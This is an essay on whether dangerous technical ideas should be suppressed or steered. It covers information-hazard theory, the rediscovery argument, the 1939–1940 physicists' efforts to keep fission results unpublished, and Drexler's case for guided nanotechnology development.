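# Dangerous Technical Ideas: Whether to Suppress Them or Steer Their Development

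## The choice between withholding a dangerous idea and steering its use

People sometimes foresee a dangerous technology before anyone has built it. A physicist may realize that a reaction could power a bomb, or a biologist may realize that a small change to a virus would defeat a vaccine, when few others have noticed. That person can keep quiet, try to stop others from pursuing the idea, or let the work go ahead but try to steer it so that useful and protective applications arrive before harmful ones. Scientists, engineers and governments have faced this choice over nuclear fission, nanotechnology, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence, and have often disagreed about it.

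Suppression is any attempt to stop people from discussing, researching, publishing or building an idea, whether by self-restraint, agreement, law or force. Steering means letting development go ahead while influencing its order, form, safeguards and users so that good uses come first. The two can overlap. A laboratory that builds a machine but lets only a few people use it is both steering its use and withholding access.

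### Five things to restrain

Arguments about "stopping" a technology often run together five activities that a person, a profession or a state can restrain separately.

| Object of restraint | What the restraint stops | What can still go on |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Talking or writing about the possibility, even in general terms | Private thought and study |
| Research | The experiments and calculations that would settle whether and how it works | Debate about the danger; work on protection |
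| Publication | Release of results, or of some of their details | The research itself; sharing with chosen colleagues |
| Construction | Building the device, organism or system | Theory, and open argument about it |
| Spread to new users | Access for people beyond those who already have the technique | Use by the first holders |

People who oppose restricting research on a dangerous subject often support restricting what is published about it. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), a set of recommendations for organisations that study whether AI systems could be conscious, favours research and broad openness about its findings. But it advises a team that believed it had built a conscious system to keep the full technical details from the public, because others might copy the system and mistreat it. It also accepts that some research is too hazardous to do at all, and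 that other research is worth doing despite hazardous results if the team can keep those results secure. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* discusses hazards that are already public but deliberately does not cite sources for them, on the ground that each new link makes dangerous details a little easier to find.

The spread of a technique to new users is a separate concern because something harmless among specialists can become dangerous when many people can use it. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) discusses this using the security specialist Bruce Schneier's concept of "technique propagation". A few experts who know how to cheat a payphone cause little loss, but a program that lets anyone with a mobile phone call for free causes a great deal, even though its users don't need to understand how it works.

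Researchers can also choose how much to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what AI researchers can release: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Each helps a different set of people. A result alone is of little use to an unskilled attacker, though it may prompt other researchers to write a tool that he could use.

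### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that the spread, or possible spread, of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, and calling something an information hazard identifies a risk but is not a verdict on the information. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* explains that the hazard exists as soon as there is some reason to expect harm. Researchers who describe a technology that looks dangerous have therefore created an information hazard, even if the technology later proves safe.

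Bostrom catalogues several dozen types of information hazard, and three bear directly on whether to disclose an idea. A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb to work out the rest. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent possibility, even one already in the open literature. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, and a public debate about society's worst vulnerabilities shortens the search.

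What withholding can achieve depends on the type of hazard. A scientist can deal with a data hazard by publishing a finding without the sequence. An idea hazard is harder to contain, because one sentence may give the idea away. Trying to contain an attention hazard can make matters worse. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices a clumsy effort at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable and look harder.

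### The al-Qaeda example

In a well-known story that illustrates the attention hazard, al-Qaeda took up biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how much they feared such weapons. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states this as fact in half a sentence.

The main evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's deputy chief, sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. The journalist Alan Cullison found al-Qaeda's files on computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led intervention of 2001, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri wrote that his side became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they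 were simple to make from easily available materials. He may have had in mind William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who in November 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same quantity of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Zawahiri and Atif started a small chemical and biological programme the month after the message.

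George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. If he was right, another group's attack prompted the interest, and discretion by American officials would not have prevented it. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's effort after September 2001 to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) refers to roughly fifteen years of attempts to acquire such weapons by the summer of 2003, which puts the first of them long before Cohen's broadcast. He also argues that al-Qaeda's leaders chose weapons for their effect on a particular target and gave little weight to ease of manufacture, which fits poorly with the claim that talk of easy manufacture persuaded them.

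Zawahiri's message is still good evidence that public alarm directed him to one class of weapon. He says so himself, and the programme followed within weeks. The message does not show that the alarm made al-Qaeda want to kill on a large scale.

The programme also failed to produce a weapon. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and the group abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar when the intervention began. Pita and Gunaratna point out that even military programmes had found anthrax spores hard to produce on a large scale. The idea that caught Zawahiri's attention was therefore partly untrue, and by Bostrom's definition only the true part, that the agents are deadly, counts as an information hazard.

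### The rediscovery argument

EA Forum's *Information hazard*, a short reference entry, divides the question of how far to suppress dangerous information into a moral part and an empirical part. The moral part includes whether knowledge is good in itself and whether it is wrong to restrict liberty. The empirical part is what suppression would actually achieve, and the most common case against silence rests on it. That case depends on independent rediscovery, which happens when someone reaches a withheld idea without having learned it from those who withheld it. Set out as premises, it runs:

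1. Other people can reach the idea.
2. They will do so soon.
3. Silence therefore buys little time.
4. Silence also has costs, because it deprives others of a warning, of the chance to criticise the idea, and of a start on defences.
5. So it is better to speak, and to steer what follows.

The time in the third premise is how long the attempt to withhold an idea delays its spread.

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) supports the first two premises for machine learning. If one institute declines to publish a high-stakes result, another may make the same discovery and publish it, and people inside the first institute may defy that decision for a competitive edge. The paper concludes that in many cases the knowledge will eventually become widely available. It still recommends that researchers abstain from some questions and restrict the spread of some findings while society prepares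 for the rest. Expecting a discovery to leak is therefore compatible with thinking it worth withholding for a while.

Two cases from biology show what the fourth premise means in practice. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had added an immune-system gene to the virus that causes mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could result. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it suggested that a vaccine alone would not be enough, while others thought it offered only danger.

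In the second case, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment, which meant that few groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake.

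Secrecy can also benefit the people who impose it. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A review committee would decide what to withhold, with an outside member for the more significant claims. A public log would record the kind of material withheld, the names of those who signed the decision, and the date for reconsidering it. The log would make those people accountable, but adversaries could also learn from each entry that there is something worth finding.

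### Where the argument is open to challenge

The argument does not provide the evidence needed to move from the first premise to the second. If others can reach an idea, they may do so in four months or in forty years, and "only a matter of time" is true in either case. A discoverer who now finds the idea obvious is poorly placed to judge how long others will take. Research on simultaneous discovery can narrow the range, but it cannot settle a particular case.

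The argument also does not specify whether the other discoverers are rival laboratories or attackers. Lewis and colleagues argue that the value of secrecy depends on who the likely misusers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know an easily discovered fact already or will soon find it, so publication mainly helps everyone else. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may never work out even an easily discovered fact alone. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly conclude that publication most helps people of middling ability, who can use the knowledge but could not discover it. Rediscovery by experts elsewhere does not help these people unless those experts publish too.

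Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than whether another group will soon publish the same thing. The proposal is persuasive when the expected rediscoverers are colleagues, because if every laboratory publishes on the assumption that the others will, together they make the assumption true. It is weaker when some rivals would ignore any shared rule, as a secret state programme might. A researcher who follows the rule alone then accepts the disadvantages of silence but does little to delay the idea's rediscovery.

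The third premise treats a short delay as nearly worthless, but the value of a delay depends on what people can do in the meantime. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly tell the manufacturer first and the public later. Engineers can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users over the internet, so a brief silence is enough. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that other fields work this way, because some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, and a building with a flawed lock system may need new locks on every door. Where no defence is in prospect, neither a few months of silence nor early publication will produce one, and early publication may arm attackers sooner. Delay has its own risk, because the surrounding technology keeps changing, and an idea that comes out ten years late may reach many more people who can act on it. Lewis and colleagues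 note that information becomes more hazardous when the technique needed to exploit it is about to become much cheaper.

Even if the first four premises hold, the fifth does not follow directly. Speaking about a danger gives the speaker no control over what listeners do next. There are also options between silence and open publication, such as telling officials and vetted experts, or announcing a danger while withholding the method. Speaking and steering is only one of several strategies, as the engineer Eric Drexler recognised when he listed the options for nanotechnology. An argument against banning discussion of a technology may not apply to a ban on building it.

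The next person to discover the idea may be more or less careful than the first. By staying silent, the first discoverer loses the chance to attach a warning before someone less careful releases the idea, which was the Australian government's worry about mousepox. But if the next discoverer would be more careful, announcing the idea now prevents them from introducing it better later. The person deciding seldom knows which to expect. As more people find the idea, it becomes more likely that at least one will release it, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* observes that a single well-meaning scientist can do so irreversibly. Someone who has kept quiet can still announce the idea later, as long as nobody else has done so first.

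## Nuclear fission, 1939–1940: physicists try to keep results unpublished

In 1939 and 1940 a small group of physicists, most of them refugees in the United States, tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of journals because they feared that German scientists would use it to build a bomb. Their first attempt failed within a few weeks, and their second, a year later, succeeded. Many of their letters and telegrams survive, so historians can compare what they argued at the time with what they remembered afterwards.

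### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of this in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, working in Sweden and Denmark, soon explained it as fission. One fission releases a lot of energy for a single atom, but a power station or a bomb needs an enormous number of fissions, so each has to set off others. The splitting nucleus must therefore release neutrons, and enough of those must split more nuclei.

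Some of the neutrons released by fission escape from the uranium, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Suppose, for illustration, that 45 per cent of the released neutrons cause another fission. If each fission releases two neutrons, 1,000 fissions lead to 900, then to 810, and after fifty rounds to about five. If each releases 2.5 neutrons, 1,000 fissions lead to 1,125, and after fifty rounds to about 360,000. A small difference in the number of neutrons per fission could therefore determine whether fission was a laboratory curiosity or a source of power and perhaps of explosives, and in January 1939 nobody had measured that number.

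Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Germany and published their results, so the only thing physicists in America could still hide from their German colleagues was whether fission released neutrons, and how many.

### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission. He reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one that struck it, the process could sustain itself. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret, warning that the idea might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), explains that a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict what others did with his work.

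Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949, although nobody could have built a working device from it. He described a nuclear chain reaction sustained by neutrons and a plant that would draw off the heat. He did not describe fission or a bomb, and he could not name an element that would sustain the reaction. Some of his reactions relied on clusters of neutrons, which nobody had observed. An early version mentioned uranium and thorium as possible materials, but he removed the passage.

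Szilard did not expect German scientists to respect a patent. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), thinks Szilard wanted to get British military experts to examine the idea and hoped they would pay for research, but they did not. In 1935 Szilard also proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues found secrecy alien, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the reactions he had in mind at the time. In December 1938 Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He cancelled the request a month later, after hearing about fission.

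### Fermi's objection and the letter to Joliot

In January 1939 Szilard expected two people above all to look for neutrons from fission: Enrico Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Szilard recounts in his memoir drafts, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that any results ought to stay secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent, and Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

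Joliot, in Paris, had already offered Szilard the use of a high-voltage laboratory for an experiment (Joliot 1937). On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to warn him that fission might release neutrons, that a chain reaction might follow, and that it might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He added that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not decided, and he would send a cable if they did.

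In his letter to Joliot, Szilard called withholding publication a precaution and asked for Joliot's opinion. He later remembered writing that he personally thought nobody should publish if neutrons turned up, but the letter contains no such statement. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. According to Weart, Fermi said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski therefore had a vague warning from Szilard and good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. When no cable came for weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

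### The measurements of March 1939

On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission in a one-afternoon experiment at Columbia, using radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 from a friend. Fermi and Herbert Anderson, using a different method in the same department, found them at about the same time, as did Joliot's team in Paris. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

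The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard wanted to delay publication, and he and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about it in Washington. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and agreed to have the journal hold the papers. Then they learned that Joliot's group had announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

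Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons, the figure that mattered most, was still unpublished. He also thought the Americans could put pressure on Joliot by staying silent, since they would know his results but he would not know theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department. While he considered it, Szilard's friends began recruiting everyone else.

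The plan they cabled to Europe on 31 March dealt with the most obvious objection, that scientists who kept quiet would lose credit for their discoveries. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the editors would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but he went along with the attempt. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium went along too.

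Weart judges that the effort came very close to succeeding. That is a fair description of the negotiations, since by early April only the French had not agreed. It is less clear that the secret would have held if they had, because manuscripts would have been passing between laboratories in four countries and German physicists already knew to look for neutrons.

### Joliot's refusal

Around 5 April the French team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had told the press in February that Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons. Szilard answered that Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect of fission, and that his group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he favoured publishing at once. On 7 April his team sent an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission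 to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April.

Joliot gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he had been one of the first to understand Szilard's concern, but that others besides his team and the people Szilard had warned were working on the question. He added that the press and the journals had already explained how fission might serve as a source of energy. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. Szilard could not have met that condition, because some of those laboratories were in Germany and the agreement was meant to keep results from them.

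Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, that Joliot apparently refused because of one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart collected later recollections from members of the French team, who described wider motives. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they thought was much nearer than a bomb. In his letter to Szilard, Joliot had called the rival work and the press coverage his only reasons, but he had little cause to discuss his funding with Szilard, so the later recollections are probably more complete.

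Joliot's letter contains an early form of the rediscovery argument, that others would soon find the same result, but he overestimated the competition. Weart found that only one other laboratory, at Columbia, was then carrying out a similar experiment. The experiment required a strong radioactive source, some ingenuity and an existing interest in chain reactions. Three groups had reached the result within weeks of each other, which supports the argument, but they worked in only two laboratories, and Szilard was in touch with both. Joliot's point about the press was stronger. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that by 30 April the *New York Times* was running a headline about a vision of the earth "rocked by isotope blast".

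Pegram also decided in favour of publication. By Szilard's account, Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew of the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was already out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to say nothing. If this account is right, Rabi mistook a case of successful secrecy for evidence that secrecy had failed. However, Szilard heard the story second-hand from Pegram, and others at Columbia had told Pegram that restricting publication was futile and an undesirable break with scientific custom.

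The French estimate was too high, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a serious prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the publication prompted official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

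Withholding the results might therefore have delayed the German project, but it might also have delayed the British one, which mattered greatly to the Allies. Wellerstein argues that the real turning point for the American programme came in 1941, when British scientists persuaded senior American officials that a bomb was feasible. Szilard's plan would have reduced the risk of delaying the British project, because British physicists would have received the French figures privately.

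### Self-censorship in 1940

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish a "second line of defense" when they did. The questions came up the following spring. By then Britain, France and Germany were at war and their scientists had stopped publishing on fission, but American journals were still printing papers about it. In April 1940 Szilard raised secrecy at a meeting of the uranium committee President Roosevelt had appointed the previous autumn. The only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

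Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper in which he calculated that a reactor of uranium and carbon would very probably run, and had asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to pressure the government, which learned through Albert Einstein that Szilard would publish unless it acted. In late April he persuaded Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

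The measurement of how much graphite absorbs neutrons was harder to keep unpublished because it was Fermi's. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, would work if it absorbed very few. Fermi and Anderson measured the absorption in the spring of 1940 and found it extremely small. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram then asked him not to publish, and he complied.

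In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which slow neutrons do not split. Turner predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He thought the idea too speculative to do any harm but wondered whether he should hold the paper back. Szilard realized that the idea might be extremely important. He replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not yet exist, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

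Even so, in the journal's 15 June issue, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported observing the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen any connection between their work and the fission problem, so an appeal to authors' discretion could not have stopped them. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a more systematic arrangement. He had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors sent him any paper they had doubts about. He circulated it to the five other members of a subcommittee on uranium, among them Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner, and told the editor whether to print it. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was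 voluntary. The parent committee later covered every field of possible military interest, and it still existed in name in June 1945.

### What had changed since 1939

By the summer of 1940, fewer people had to agree to withhold fission results, though the field had not shrunk. Turner's review of the subject, published that January, cited nearly a hundred papers, all from the year or so since Hahn and Strassmann announced their discovery. In 1939 the plan had needed the consent of laboratories in four countries, and one refusal was enough to end it. The war had since stopped British and French scientists from publishing, and Breit had only to persuade Americans. Soviet scientists could still publish, but Breit did not make American restraint depend on theirs.

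The war also made physicists more willing to withhold results. As the German army pursued the last French forces, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was in many respects on a war footing. In the spring of 1939, Fermi, Bohr and Joliot had all thought a bomb unlikely for many years, so the harm from publishing seemed too remote to justify breaking with scientific custom.

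The physicists could control publication through the journals. Nearly every important American physics paper went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Tate had known about the 1939 plan, but he could do nothing about a paper that Joliot sent to *Nature*. Once the aim was to control American publication, a few editors could hold back most of the papers.

A standing committee had further advantages over appeals from one physicist to another. Its members knew what other groups were doing, so they could recognise a dangerous result when its authors did not. Breit also offered authors some protection, since he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had also worried about the reputation young physicists would lose by keeping quiet, and had suggested paying them extra to make up for it.

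Physicists set up this system as a temporary emergency measure, but it lasted much longer than they intended. Wellerstein traces a gradual change from individual self-censorship to censorship through the journals, then secrecy under civilian government agencies, and by 1943 military secrecy. Even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

### Did secrecy about graphite set back the German project?

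The argument that secrecy made a difference depends on a measurement by Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists. In January 1941 he and Peter Jensen reported a figure for the absorption of neutrons by carbon that was more than twice Fermi's unpublished one. German researchers gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a rare substance that they never obtained enough of. Weart suggests that if Fermi's figure had been published, the course of the war might conceivably have been different.

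A similar mistake in Britain strengthens the argument. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England when France fell, obtained too high a figure for carbon at Cambridge, probably because their graphite was impure. Because they were working with the Allies, someone could eventually check their result against Fermi's, while Bothe had nothing to check his against.

Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, endorsed the story in a 1967 interview, saying that Bothe's values were too high and that his colleagues had assumed they were correct. This is weak evidence because Heisenberg was blaming someone else. The historian Mark Walker had challenged the uncritical acceptance of such claims, but EPJ, a publisher of physics journals, notes that people still widely attribute the German decision to Bothe's error.

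Patrick Park of Princeton University and his colleagues reject that explanation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024). They show that American and German scientists both used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, so none of the wartime measurements of absorption was reliable. Bothe's graphite, which came from Siemens, also contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite Fermi had considered. It was unsuitable for a reactor, and giving it up was a reasonable decision. Park and his colleagues argue that the Americans succeeded mainly because they could obtain exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for their graphite, and less because of any advantage in the laboratory.

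This weakens the story of Bothe's blunder more than it weakens the claim that secrecy mattered. If Fermi had published his figure, German physicists would have learned that purer graphite might work, and they could have looked for some. It is unclear whether they could have made enough of it in wartime, and if Park and his colleagues are right about the raw material, they would have struggled. Secrecy probably deprived the Germans of a useful clue, but nobody has shown that the clue would have led them to a working reactor, and a bomb would have been even further off.

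Szilard also could not have foreseen how the secret would hold. Bothe began his own measurements within months and reported them about eight months after Fermi's result. With purer graphite, he might have reached the same result then. The delay gained through secrecy lasted as long as it did because Bothe's independent measurements went wrong.

Turner's paper, by contrast, was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and other physicists soon had the same idea. Smyth mentions a letter of 28 December 1940 in which Cockcroft recommended investigating plutonium. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had proposed something very similar to the army in July 1940, less than two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. McMillan and Abelson's published letter had supplied part of the reasoning, so it is hard to say how long the idea would have stayed hidden if Breit's committee had started work a few weeks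 earlier.

### Flyorov and the silence in American journals

Secrecy may also have alerted the Soviet Union. In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron striking it. No American responded. According to the usual account, Flyorov searched the foreign journals early in 1942, while serving in the air force, and found that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

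The United States had no large secret project to detect in 1940, when some accounts say Soviet physicists in general inferred that one was under way. By Smyth's figures, the government had allotted $6,000 for materials by February 1940. Its first research contract, for $40,000, took effect that November, and a year later all the approved projects together came to about $300,000. Fission papers disappeared from journals because Breit's committee was withholding them, before the government had decided to build anything, and because physicists were leaving for other war work, such as radar. A reader in Moscow could not have told these causes apart.

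Flyorov's inference of 1942 was much better. American officials had decided in December 1941 to expand the uranium work, although a full programme to produce bombs began only late in 1942. Bostrom's warning that concealment can advertise the value of a secret applies here. But the Soviet Union was interested in fission before Flyorov's letter. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists had written to their Academy of Sciences about uranium at around the time of Joliot's publication in 1939, and by the end of 1941 Soviet intelligence had reports of the British work on a bomb. The silence in the journals gave Flyorov a good argument for reviving research that the German invasion had interrupted, but his government already had better evidence from its spies.

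## Nanotechnology: Drexler's case against suppression and for guided development

In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler wrote about nanotechnology, which nobody yet knew how to build, whereas the fission physicists of 1939 had argued over existing measurements. He believed that nanotechnology could one day destroy life on Earth, but that trying to stop it would leave people in more danger. He wanted the democracies to develop it first, with strong precautions, and to use their lead to build defences.

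### Assemblers and runaway replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", robots about the size of bacteria that would build products by joining individual molecules. A computer program would direct each one, so an assembler could make almost anything, including another assembler. If each copy took an hour, one assembler would become about 17 million in a day and 280 trillion in two. Drexler warned that replicators able to feed on almost anything could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the "grey goo" problem. He also worried that a state with replicating assemblers could build an arsenal almost overnight, fill its cities with tiny surveillance devices, and stop needing its citizens as workers.

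### Did Drexler keep the idea to himself?

Drexler is usually said to have had the idea in 1977, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he published his first paper on it in 1981. According to a story that circulates online, he put off writing because he feared the consequences, but changed his mind when he saw several fields moving towards the technology without any realistic criticism. If the story is true, he gave up on silence because he expected others to arrive at the idea independently.

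The evidence for the story is thin. It circulates without a citation, and one version, in which Drexler waited until he wrote *Engines of Creation*, does not fit the dates. The historian Patrick McCray summarises Drexler's 1981 paper in *California Dreamin'*, an essay on Californian technological enthusiasts. According to McCray, Drexler argued that engineers who could design proteins could make molecular devices, use those to make better ones, and eventually build materials to complex atomic specifications. Drexler had therefore published the central idea five years before the book appeared in 1986, and in the years between he could have been withholding only the dangers and the wider consequences.

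Drexler's work on space projects could explain the gap between 1977 and 1981. McCray records that between 1975 and 1982 he published articles and papers on asteroid mining, solar sails and other space topics. A student with those commitments might well take four years to turn a speculative idea into a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Drexler's book dismisses personal restraint in a few sentences and does not mention his having tried it. The motive in the story also matches the book's argument so closely that someone may have read the argument back into his life. He may still have hesitated, since a private decision may leave little evidence, but the story has too little support to count as a case of attempted silence.

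There is better evidence that he reached the idea independently. In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at the California Institute of Technology about arranging matter atom by atom. McCray writes that the talk helped inspire Drexler. But Drexler told the anthropologist Chris Toumey that he first came across a mention of it in *Physics Today* while looking for references for his 1981 paper. Toumey (2005) explains in *Apostolic Succession* that the magazine had discussed the talk in 1979. By his own account, Drexler was already writing up the idea when he learned of Feynman's. He was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but he had little reason to misremember in this direction, because he often invoked Feynman as the founder of the field and a direct debt would have strengthened the connection.

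Feynman's talk was published in 1960 but attracted little attention. One member of the audience recalled that most people thought he was trying to be funny. Toumey found three citations of the talk in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s, and the inventors of the microscope that first made single atoms visible on a surface told Toumey it had not influenced them. Drexler independently rediscovered the idea about two decades after Feynman published it, even though nobody was hiding it.

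A commentary in The New Atlantis points out that Drexler drew extensively on the molecular machinery of living cells, which Feynman had barely mentioned. The growth of protein science in the 1970s may have made the idea of nanotechnology easier to find than in 1959.

### The options for stopping research

In chapter 12 of his book, Drexler treats nanotechnology and advanced AI together and works through the possible responses to them. He begins with personal restraint, in which individual researchers decline to do dangerous work. He observes that most people already refrain, because they are not researchers, and that others will carry the work forward. This is a very short version of the rediscovery argument, and he does not estimate how soon those others would succeed.

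He then considered local suppression, through laws against certain research in a city, a country or an alliance. He argued that a popular movement can win such laws only where the public holds power, so its greatest success would be to hold back the democracies and let a more repressive state take the lead. Drexler thought this worse than unilateral nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons cannot occupy territory or govern people, so a disarmed population could still resist. An aggressor with assemblers and advanced AI could rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis". A failed campaign would also do harm, by wasting activists' energy and alienating researchers who shared their concerns. He still expected the approach to be popular, because people know that stopping a local polluter reduces local pollution.

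This argument depends on how close the nearest rival is. A country ten years ahead could halt some research for a year or two and keep its lead, but a country one year ahead could not. Drexler believed the democracies led the world in software and biotechnology, and his plan required them to use part of that lead to proceed cautiously. He did not estimate the size of the lead, so he could not show that every local ban would forfeit it.

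Drexler found a verifiable worldwide ban "more promising" but thought it would fail for two reasons. The first was that nobody could agree where to stop. Ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. "No line defines a natural stopping point," he wrote. Nuclear weapons differ because they need certain isotopes of rare metals, which separate work on them from other activities.

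The other obstacle is inspection. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors could limit the size of a secret nuclear force. Replicators would be microscopic and AI software intangible, so Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that a laboratory somewhere, or eventually a hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough. He wrote this decades before leading AI systems came to depend on very large data centres.

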